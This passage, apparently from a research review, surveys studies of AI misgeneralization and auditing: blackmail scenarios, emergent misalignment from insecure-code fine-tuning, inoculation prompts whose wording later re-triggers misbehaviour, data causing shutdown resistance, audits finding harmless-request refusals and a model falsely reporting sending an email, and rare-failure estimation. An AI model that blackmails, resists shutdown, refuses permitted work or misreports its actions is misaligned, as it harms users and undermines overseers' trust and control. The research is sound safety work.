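Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer account of this work, that the cause was mostly a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat, which taught the model little about how to behave as an agent with tools. They think Claude therefore fell back on patterns from pretraining, including those in science fiction about badly behaved AI. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than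 Claude, which fits this explanation.

Kutasov and colleagues trained on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaves well in similar scenarios, but misaligned actions fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell further when they trained on responses that also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice. The assistant refused to misbehave in both sets of transcripts, so the further improvement must have come from something other than the choice itself.

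| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, correct action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, correct action with reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, a user asks for help with a dilemma, and the assistant has no decision of its own to make. These conversations look very different from the test, yet 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of close imitations. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. A Claude model had rewritten every response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Without this rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%.

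Training a model on scenarios that closely resemble a test can also make the test misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios similar to the blackmail test and had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. A designer who looked only at the blackmail test would have had little reason to prefer either model.

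Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. This training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Models that started with better behaviour continued to behave better throughout later reinforcement learning.

The experiments are stronger evidence than the later perfect scores because Anthropic had finished pretraining the experimental models before it published the blackmail scenario, while newer models may have learned about the scenario from their training data. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect these methods to stop a model from exploiting rewards in an environment that encourages it. A better explanation of the intended objective doesn't remove the incentive that the specified objective creates.

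### Insecure code and malicious advice

A model can also learn something much broader than its examples seem to contain. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, without any warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests.

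The fine-tuned GPT-4o also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for flawed code, for example to teach a class. Training on this data did not produce similar misalignment. They suggest that the model responds to the intention the examples imply. The same flawed code seems malicious when an assistant gives it to an unsuspecting user, but helpful when a teacher has asked for it.

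Betley and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralization because the harmful answers are scattered across subjects and don't serve a particular goal. But both can arise because the training examples don't specify how the model should behave in other cases.

Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and it tended to be more severe in larger models. Stopping training early avoided it in most cases while preserving over 90% of task performance. Betley and colleagues had followed a 32-billion-parameter model through training and doubted that early stopping would be enough.

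Small details of the data also matter. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared the same content written as advice and as code. Harmful medical advice, for example, became a function that returned the advice. This change of format roughly halved the misalignment on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found at first that a few good examples could reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in a surface feature, their length. After the researchers removed that difference, the models could again go back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour.

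### Old names for birds

Even harmless data can have a surprisingly broad effect. In an earlier experiment, Betley and other researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on obsolete 19th-century names for American birds. The model then answered questions on unrelated subjects as if it were living in that century. The effect was much weaker in open models.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that open models trained on outdated bird names can strongly adopt a 19th-century manner if the names come with other data. In their examples, a user with a particular first name asks for a bird and receives an outdated name. These examples had little effect alone. When the researchers added similar requests from other users, answered with names still in use, the 19th-century manner appeared in more than 70% of answers to the user with that first name, even on general questions,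 but rarely in answers to anyone else.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. With only the outdated names, every example contains both a request for a bird and the same user's name, so the data can't show which of the two goes with the old-fashioned manner. Training tends to associate the manner with the request, so answers to questions about other subjects change little. Adding the examples with modern names rules out the request, because they also answer requests for birds, and leaves the user's name as the explanation.

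The modern names therefore act as distinguishing cases, but they lead the model to a rule nobody would want. Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern with harmful traits. A developer may inspect two sets of training data separately, find each harmless, and still get a bad result from combining them.

### Changing the lesson with an instruction

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) changed what a model learned by adding one sentence to each training example. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used Spanish and capital letters in response to unrelated requests too.

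They then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each example. When they tested the model without the instruction, it answered in English but still often used capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model kept the Spanish but stopped capitalising. The answers in the training data were the same in all three cases.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted habit easier to predict. Training changes a model most where its predictions are wrong. A model instructed to speak Spanish already predicts Spanish answers, so training puts less pressure on it to change how it speaks in general. It still doesn't predict the capitals, so it learns to use them everywhere.

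The method, called *inoculation prompting*, also works on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced misaligned answers for three data sets, and the models still learned the narrow tasks. The instruction has to describe the unwanted behaviour. For the insecure code, a similar sentence that mentioned writing code but not errors did not help. Another paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that instructions which bring out the bad behaviour more strongly before training suppress it better afterwards. This may explain the control experiment with insecure code, since a user's request for flawed code also makes the flaws unsurprising.

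However, inoculation can leave the behaviour in place under rarer conditions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that inoculated models behaved better on standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the training instruction. Sometimes a harmless instruction with similar wording, or even one with the opposite meaning, triggered the misbehaviour. They also retested GPT-4.1 after training it on the insecure code that users had asked for. It gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but about 7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned an educational purpose.

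Diluting bad examples with good ones, or training on good examples afterwards, had the same weakness. Training on text the model had written itself reduced the problem in some models but didn't eliminate it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved inoculation to an earlier stage of training and used an invented word as the cue. Prompts containing the word still increased misalignment, often even when they negated the instruction.

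These methods may still be worth using because they reduce bad behaviour overall, but they make the remaining failures harder to find. The bad training data fits two rules equally well: always misbehave, or misbehave only when a prompt resembles the prompts in that data. An ordinary test contains few prompts that would reveal the second rule.

### Choosing between two policies

Reinforcement learning can produce a similar split by favouring one of several policies a model has already learned. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model to demonstrate this. They put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each multiple-choice question, and the questions under the two labels were identical.

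The researchers then trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers questions with label A and refuses those with label B, while "Bob" does the reverse. The trained model began its answers as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning using only questions with label A and rewarded correct answers.

| | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
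|---|---|---|
| Answers as Alice | about 50% | almost 100% |
| Accuracy with label A | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy with label B | 40% | 0% |

The model could still answer the questions, since it answered the same ones correctly under label A. Rewarding it under that label had selected Alice, who refuses everything under label B. Training on label B instead produced the opposite result.

To explain the selection, Barzdukas and colleagues treat the model as a mixture of fixed policies. The model follows policy i with probability wᵢ, and this policy earns an average reward of rᵢ in training. The average reward of the whole mixture is r̄ = Σwᵢrᵢ. Each weight depends on an adjustable number ηᵢ, through wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ)/Σⱼexp(ηⱼ). Gradient ascent, which changes these numbers in the direction that raises the reward fastest, then gives

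dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

A policy gains weight relative to policies that receive less reward. The formula doesn't include a policy's behaviour on prompts outside the training set, so training can select one that fails on all of those prompts.

The factor wᵢ also magnifies initial differences between policies that earn the same reward. Suppose three policies start with weights of 30%, 20% and 50%. The first two answer every training question correctly, and the third always fails. By the time training has reduced the third policy's weight to 1%, the first two have weights of about 82% and 17%, so the ratio between them has risen from 1.5 to almost 5. If real models behave anything like this, training would magnify a small initial preference between two rules that fit the data equally well. Midtraining might then have a large effect because it changes those preferences before the main training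 begins.

Barzdukas and colleagues also tried six labels and 20 policies, each of which answered questions under three labels and refused the rest. Rewarding correct answers under three of the labels raised accuracy under those labels to about 60% and reduced it to zero under the others. In another version, the labels were years, and each policy refused questions dated after its cut-off. Training on 2025 questions raised accuracy for that year, and training on 2026 questions then did the same for 2026, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. Regular retraining on recent cases would not help a model like this with the next year's questions.

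The set-up is very artificial. Barzdukas and colleagues put the competing policies into the model themselves, labelled every prompt, and had the model name the policy it was following. They got the same general pattern with larger models, with two different question sets instead of labels, and with policies that reasoned in different languages instead of giving names. But they made these changes one at a time and found it difficult to combine them. The experiment shows that successful training can cause this kind of failure, but not how often ordinary models contain such policies. Rewards can also have the opposite effect. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a habit that was rewarded under one personality setting and spread to others.

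### Predicting what the data will teach

Developers could avoid many of these surprises if they could predict them before training, and some patterns are fairly regular. Li, Dai and colleagues took a model before fine-tuning and compared its internal activity on a test question with its activity on the training questions. The closer the two were, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. The correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data.

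That figure somewhat overstates the method's precision. It describes averages over groups of up to 20 questions, and the researchers used the network layer that gave the best correlation, although many other layers gave similar results. They also already knew that the data would cause malicious answers. Their method predicts where a known side effect will appear, which is easier than predicting what the side effect will be.

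*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought back more of the suppressed behaviour in inoculated models when they produced internal activity similar to that of the training instruction. Similarity of internal activity predicted this better than similarity of wording. A developer could use this measure to choose which prompts to test, provided they know which instruction to compare them with.

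Predicting an unknown side effect from the data is much harder. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, asked machine learning researchers to read examples from training data sets and choose which of eight behaviours each set would cause. The behaviours included resisting shutdown, acting distressed and speaking as if in the 19th century. After excluding four people who failed an attention check, Ye and colleagues had 168 predictions from 21 researchers, covering 64 data sets.

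Many of the data sets caused more than one of the eight behaviours, so Ye and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it named any of them. They also scored the predictions more strictly, accepting only the behaviour that each data set was meant to cause.

| Scoring | Guessing at random | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour that the data caused | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the target behaviour | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

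The researchers did a little better than chance under both rules. They were more accurate when they were more confident, which suggests they could partly tell which cases were difficult. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's most capable models at the time, did much better than the researchers. Larger models weren't always more accurate than smaller ones.

As evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol could infer something from the examples, the 57% under strict scoring is better than the 86%. When the model missed the target behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the data sets caused. Someone who gave that answer every time, without reading any data, would have scored about 67%, more than the researchers scored.

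A developer faces a harder task than choosing from eight behaviours, because nobody gives them a list that includes the right answer. However, many of the data sets had effects that were deliberately hard to anticipate, so the scores may underestimate how well people can predict the effects of ordinary training data. Probably no human reader could predict some effects from the data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a model that became misaligned after training on number sequences written by a misaligned model, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

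Any prediction from the data alone can also be only so accurate. Ye and colleagues found that some data sets caused a behaviour in one training run but not in a repeat run. Dubiński and colleagues saw similar variation between inoculated models that differed only in their random seed. One harmless instruction brought back the suppressed behaviour in none of the answers from some models and in 90% from others.

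## Audits of released models: finding rare failures and estimating their rate

Because developers can't reliably predict from the training data what a model will learn, they and outside researchers also audit finished models. Auditors may look for failures or estimate how often failures will happen in use. An auditor who wants to know whether the door robot can fail should test it on old doors and worn latches, but a failure found that way doesn't show how often the robot will fail in use. To estimate that rate, the auditor has to choose doors at random, or at least know how much more common bad latches are in the sample than in the building.

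### Searching for failures

*Post-training*, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, usually combines many separate data sets, each with its own purpose. Murray, Qi and colleagues argue in *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) that each data set also teaches accidental patterns. For example, if the requests in a programming data set are unusually formal, the model may learn to answer formal requests with code.

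To find such failures, they built a search tool called SURF. An auditor gives it a description of a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right, and a list of attributes that a prompt can have, such as being in Russian or mentioning cars. Murray and colleagues took their attributes from the training prompts of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published all its post-training data. The search then repeats four steps:

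1. It draws up to five attributes for each of about 360 new prompts, and a language model writes a prompt to fit each combination.
2. The audited model answers every prompt.
3. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails, with scores above 70 reserved for unambiguous failures.
4. The tool keeps the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far. Each attribute's new weight is the total score of the kept prompts that have it, and the next round draws attributes in proportion to their weights.

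Suppose the kept prompts score 90, 80 and 70, and the first two ask about inventions and the third about chemistry. Inventions then has a weight of 170 and chemistry 70, so the next round will use inventions more than twice as often. Different searches settle on different attributes, so Murray and colleagues usually ran 15 in parallel.

Every audited model had failures. Asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. When someone wrote that they had accidentally locked their son in his room, Claude Opus 4.5 treated the message as an amusing riddle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine programming request because the code mentioned vouchers and invoices. GPT-5.1 responded with a program to a few sentences about what to do in different weather, apparently because they contained the word "if". The table gives the share of 75 search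 results that showed each failure.

| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Contradicting a correct user | Analysis that ignores distress | Needless code | Needless mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 52% | 12% | 28% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 39% | 91% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 9% | 39% | 32% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 23% | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 | 13% | 12% | 88% | 12% | 8% |
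| Grok 4.1 mini | 100% | 13% | 60% | 4% | 24% |
| Tülu 3 | 97% | 85% | 100% | 47% | 13% |

The searches try tens of thousands of prompts and return 75 of the worst, so these percentages don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. Sonnet 4.5's 100% means that the search found 75 harmless requests that the model refused. That could happen whether the model refuses 1 ordinary harmless request in 10 or 1 in 10,000. Low figures are ambiguous too. Murray and colleagues say that the models may have handled mathematics better, or that their search may have been worse at finding this kind of failure.

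The failures generally recurred when prompts were reworded and resampled. In nine of the experiments, Murray and colleagues reworded each of the top 45 prompts in 20 ways and drew 100 answers to each version. The average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered it only slightly. But some failures depended on the exact wording. Haiku 4.5 said no all 20 times when asked "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and never when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?", so a tester who used only the second wording would have missed the failure.

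When Murray and colleagues added Anthropic's published system prompts (the standing instructions Claude receives before a conversation) ahead of their test prompts, the failures became much rarer but did not disappear.

### Tracing failures to the training data

A second tool, TURF, searches for the training examples behind a failure. A language model first describes each training prompt and each response with ten attributes. Given a faulty answer, the tool picks out the attributes that made it faulty and finds the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data. It then counts the prompt attributes that accompany them to find the most common ones.

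When Tülu 3 answered elaborately worded questions with unwanted code, 831 of the 1,000 matches came from prompts with highly formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in one programming data set. These counts show only a correlation, so Murray and colleagues also retrained models to test one explanation directly.

About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples reject false claims about inventions, such as a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. The model also learned to reject true claims, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The examples fitted both "reject false claims about inventions" and "reject any claim about an invention phrased like this". Removing some of the examples reduced the error. So did adding correctly answered questions about real inventions, which distinguish the two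 rules and which the data had lacked. Every version of the model still rejected over 90% of the false claims.

The 250 examples were only part of the cause. They belong to a set of about 11,000 that teach the model to push back against users, and leaving out the rest of that set also reduced false rejections.

Later reinforcement learning strengthened some of Tülu 3's accidental habits and weakened others, but generally did not remove them. Versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all learned the three habits that Murray and colleagues compared across sizes.

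Such habits can also distort benchmark scores. Murray and colleagues reworded 1,500 logic questions in the style of a Tülu 3 training data set that asks for yes-or-no answers. They kept the meaning of the questions and did not ask for short replies. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%, while the accuracy of Qwen2-7B, which was not trained on that data, hardly changed.

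### Later models and the rewards behind them

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports audits of two later models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. In the baseline audits, an automated auditor made a bad request bluntly, and the model refused and kept refusing however the auditor rephrased it. In more realistic versions of the same scenarios, the number of transcripts with a serious score for going along with a bad request that looked legitimate rose from 4 to 19 for Sonnet 4.6 and from 3 to 6 for Opus 4.8.

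Opus 4.8 misreported its own work more often in long tasks, with serious cases rising from 5 to 14. In some, it reported sending an email when it had no email tool, though the auditor had not asked for this. The paper attributes these failures to the length and detail of the tasks, which harder questions in the shorter audits could not have reproduced.

An auditor with access to the training process can examine the reward instead of the answers. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) compare a model's answers at successive points in training and have a language model suggest what the reward seems to favour. They keep the suggestion that explains most of the remaining reward, then repeat. For several open reward models, a short list of plain-language objectives captured over 90% of the reward's behaviour. In one safety case study,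 the list included a growing willingness to discuss illegal acts, which other methods rarely detected.

This method can expose a misspecified reward before it affects anyone. However, it looks for objectives that explain the reward across many inputs, so that isolated outliers don't distort the result. An error on 1 input in 100,000 would look like such an outlier, and a summary could omit it and still capture well over 90% of the reward's behaviour.

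### Stress-testing a written specification

A failure can also start in the model spec. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests where specs give poor guidance. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write a request that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to address a board wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats. They also wrote versions in which the user already leaned towards one value, which brought the total to over 410,000 usable requests.

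Twelve models answered the requests, and a language model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation of these scores and counted 1.5 or more as high. If six models scored 6 and six scored 3, the standard deviation would be exactly 1.5. In a varied subset of 300,000 requests, at least two models disagreed significantly on over 220,000, and most models diverged substantially on over 70,000. The requests were meant to be difficult, so these counts, like SURF's percentages, don't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use.

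They then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, using the majority verdict of three language-model judges. A response failed if the judges rated it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| 1,000 requests drawn from | All five models passed | All five models failed |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Requests on which the twelve models disagreed | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| Requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed | 17.9% | 5.1% |

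When five very different answers all fail, the specification may leave no acceptable answer. Zhang and colleagues found conflicts of this kind when a request was risky but could have come from a legitimate researcher, because helping broke the safety rules while refusing broke the instruction to assume the best intentions. In other cases the specification was too vague to separate good answers from mediocre ones. For example, every model refused to explain how to build a firearm from household items for self-defence, and the judges passed every answer, although only some suggested safer means of protection.

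The judges agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42. One response outlined a home-school science course that left out evolution and climate change at a parent's request. OpenAI's o3 passed it because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because the omissions made it misleading. A model trained on such verdicts would receive different rewards for the same answer, depending on the judge.

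Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* that disagreement between models is an indirect sign of a faulty specification. Models may disagree because their training differs, and a conflict that they all resolve the same way produces no disagreement. Zhang and colleagues had found a case of the second kind, in which every OpenAI model refused to write an essay against vaccines although the Model Spec required them to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion.

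Xie and colleagues therefore audited the text of the Model Spec itself. They divided it into 405 rules and grouped related rules of equal authority to avoid checking all of the more than 80,000 pairs. A language model then searched each group for conflicting rules, and for each conflict it had to describe a situation in which both rules applied and no response could satisfy both. It reported 13 conflicts, of which the researchers confirmed five. In one, a user supplies code with a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments and wants only code in return. One rule requires the model to leave everything else unchanged, and another requires the code to run. More training cannot make a model satisfy both rules, so the designers have to decide which one matters more.

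### Forecasting the worst query

Unlike these searches, random sampling gives a failure rate, but a count of zero is hard to interpret. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that a sample of ordinary size will almost always contain no failures whether the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. At a billion requests a day, a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ would mean a failure about every ten days, while 10⁻²⁰ would mean practically none. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), McAllister Dorman, Gillman and colleagues expect that events too unlikely to observe in testing will occur once the public uses a model.

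A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that produced a safe answer once might produce a harmful one on another try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance of a harmful answer the query's *elicitation probability*. The paper estimates it by sampling many answers, or calculates it from the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful text. This distinguishes between queries even when testing produces no harmful answers. A query with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and one with a probability of 1 in a billion would probably both pass a single test, but the first is much more likely to produce a harmful answer if asked again.

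To forecast how high these probabilities will go in a larger set of queries, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that for high scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n gives the score that one query in n should exceed.

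The line means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose that one evaluation query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶. Then −log₁₀ p has fallen from 8 to 6, and the forecast assumes that each further tenfold increase in queries will also multiply it by three-quarters.

| One query in | Exponent | Elicitation probability reached |
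|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | −6 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −4.5 | about 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −3.4 | about 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −2.5 | about 1 in 340 |

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability of any query in deployment. The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above some threshold, such as 50%. The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). The aggregate risk can be high even if no query is especially dangerous. If each of 500,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is over 99%.

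They tested the forecasts on machine-written queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and on system prompts that might lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions. The evaluations used 100 to 1,000 queries, and the simulated deployments were up to about 1,000 times larger. The table compares their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. An error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of 10.

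| Forecast | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous instructions | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, dangerous instructions | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of 10 of the truth 72% of the time, but some of the others must have been badly wrong, because the average error was 1.7. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence, and these were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

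The method assumes that only the number of queries changes between evaluation and deployment. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the kinds of query change, and they acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and people find new uses for it.

The forecast can fail even without such a change. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that a small evaluation may miss a rare kind of input. If 1 prompt in 100 million triggers a failure, a million random evaluation prompts have a 99% chance of including no such prompt, but ten billion deployment prompts will include about a hundred. The highest scores in the evaluation then come only from ordinary prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum tested 11 models on real user prompts marked as toxic, and for all 11 the forecast underestimated the highest chance of a response beginning with an offensive word.

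The forecast's error has several sources. Random variation in which prompts are sampled makes forecasts slightly too high on average with the usual settings. Where the method assumes a straight line but the true relationship is curved, the forecast can be too high or too low. Leaving out a kind of input lowers the forecast, and no forecaster can correct for this when a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones.

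Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small mock evaluation and a large mock deployment, then fine-tune the model so that the forecast from the mock evaluation matches the results in the mock deployment. They let this training lower risk scores but not raise them, because otherwise a model could become more predictable by becoming worse. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, the squared error of the forecast fell by a factor of about 60. But the model can learn to fail predictably on a rare kind of input only if the large set contains inputs of that kind.

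### Making failures common enough to count

Rare answers to a single query raise a similar problem. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave open models 313 harmful requests without trying to bypass their safety training. The table shows how many requests produced a harmful answer when each model gave only its most likely answer, and when it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

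| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Drawing 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and then weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000 and the unsafe version 1 time in 5. A sample of 1,000 answers from the unsafe version will contain about 200 harmful ones. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, and 200 × 0.0005/1,000 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. In their experiments, importance sampling matched direct counting with one-tenth to one-twentieth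 as many samples.

They also found that innocently rewording a request could change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may poorly predict the risk of another.

Importance sampling can give very inaccurate estimates if the unsafe version rarely produces some of the original model's failures. Suppose the original model has a second kind of harmful answer, also with a rate of 1 in 10,000, which the unsafe version writes only 1 time in a million. A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate will be about half the true total. If the answer appears once, its weight is 100, and the estimate jumps to about 10%, which is 500 times the true total. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that it can make an estimator collapse even when failures have become more frequent.

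Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, propose a method that depends less on sampling every kind of failure. They start with a model before and after safety fine-tuning and reverse the change that the fine-tuning made. If p_M is the probability of the next token before fine-tuning and p_N the probability after it, they sample from

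log p_α = log p_M + α(log p_M − log p_N) − log Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model and 0 the earlier one, and higher values make the suppressed failure more common.

In the main example, the model has to write a function that compares two secret codes without leaking information through its running time. At α = 4.5, the model wrote the insecure version in 124 of 1,024 samples. The probabilities of those 124 answers also show how fast the failure rate changes with α. If the rate fell by a factor of 5 for each step down in α, extrapolating 5.5 steps down to the fine-tuned model would give about 1 failure in 58,000. At that rate, 1,024 direct samples would almost certainly contain no failures.

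Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, including some for rates of a few in 100,000. The method's advantage over importance sampling was largest when failures took several forms. In one programming task, importance sampling estimated about 1/80 of the true rate because none of the programs that failed in direct testing appeared in the amplified sample, while the method's straight-line estimate was 1.3 times the true rate. But the straight-line estimate was one-eighth of the true rate in one task and five times the true rate in another. The tests covered one 8-billion-parameter model and short pieces of code, and the method works only for failures that the fine-tuning made rarer.

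For still rarer events, Parulekar and Liu split one tiny probability into a chain of larger ones (*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, 2026). A chance of 1 in a billion, for example, is nine successive chances of 1 in 10. They tested methods on small models with rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, where some existing estimators often returned exactly zero. Their own method usually did better when overestimates and underestimates mattered equally. A rival that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates mattered much more, so an auditor concerned with catastrophes might reasonably prefer it.

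### Interpreting a clean audit

If a random sample of real use contains no failures, it sets an upper limit on the failure rate for that kind of use. Reichherzer and colleagues cite an evaluation of a version of o4-mini that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs, which by the 3/n rule excludes rates above about 0.1%. They also cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a rate of 0.0% for attempts to bypass an automatic reviewer. A percentage like this is more informative when reported with the sample size. The limit also depends on the share of failures the judge detects. If it detects only half, 2,800 runs with no detected failures exclude only rates above about 0.2%.

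A targeted search that finds nothing doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate, because nobody knows how likely the search was to find a failure that existed. Auditors can get some idea of that likelihood by planting failures in a model and checking whether the search finds them, although planted failures may be easier to find than real ones.

If auditors measure the failure rate for each kind of case separately, they can recalculate the overall rate when the mix of cases changes. *SCARCE* (2026) studies how often a model will break its safety policy when a stated share of its users are attackers. Suppose the rate is 1 in 10 million for ordinary users and 1 in 100 for attackers. If 1 in 1,000 users is an attacker, the overall rate is about 1 in 100,000. If the share of attackers rises to 1 in 100, the same model's overall rate rises to about 1 in 10,000.

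Auditors can't estimate the failure rate for a kind of case they have never tested, but if they know how common it could be, they can assume the worst about it. Suppose a robot secures all 3,000 doors in a random test, and every door had a working latch. Its failure rate on doors with working latches is probably below 0.1%. If the owners know that at most 1 door in 500 in the next building will be different, they can assume the robot fails on all of those and put its total failure rate below about 0.3%. If they have no idea how many doors will be different, they can't put a useful limit on the total, however many more doors with working latches they test.

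## Incidents in deployed systems

Some failures are discovered only after a system is in use. An incident with real consequences is stronger evidence than a simulation that such failures matter, but it provides little evidence about objectives unless someone documents the cause. The questions for each case below are what the designers specified, what they intended, whether training or design had covered the situation, and whether the fault lay in the objective, in perception or in capability. The table covers the first two.

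| Case | What the designers specified | What they intended |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise car, 2023 | After some kinds of collision, pull out of traffic | Cause no further harm |
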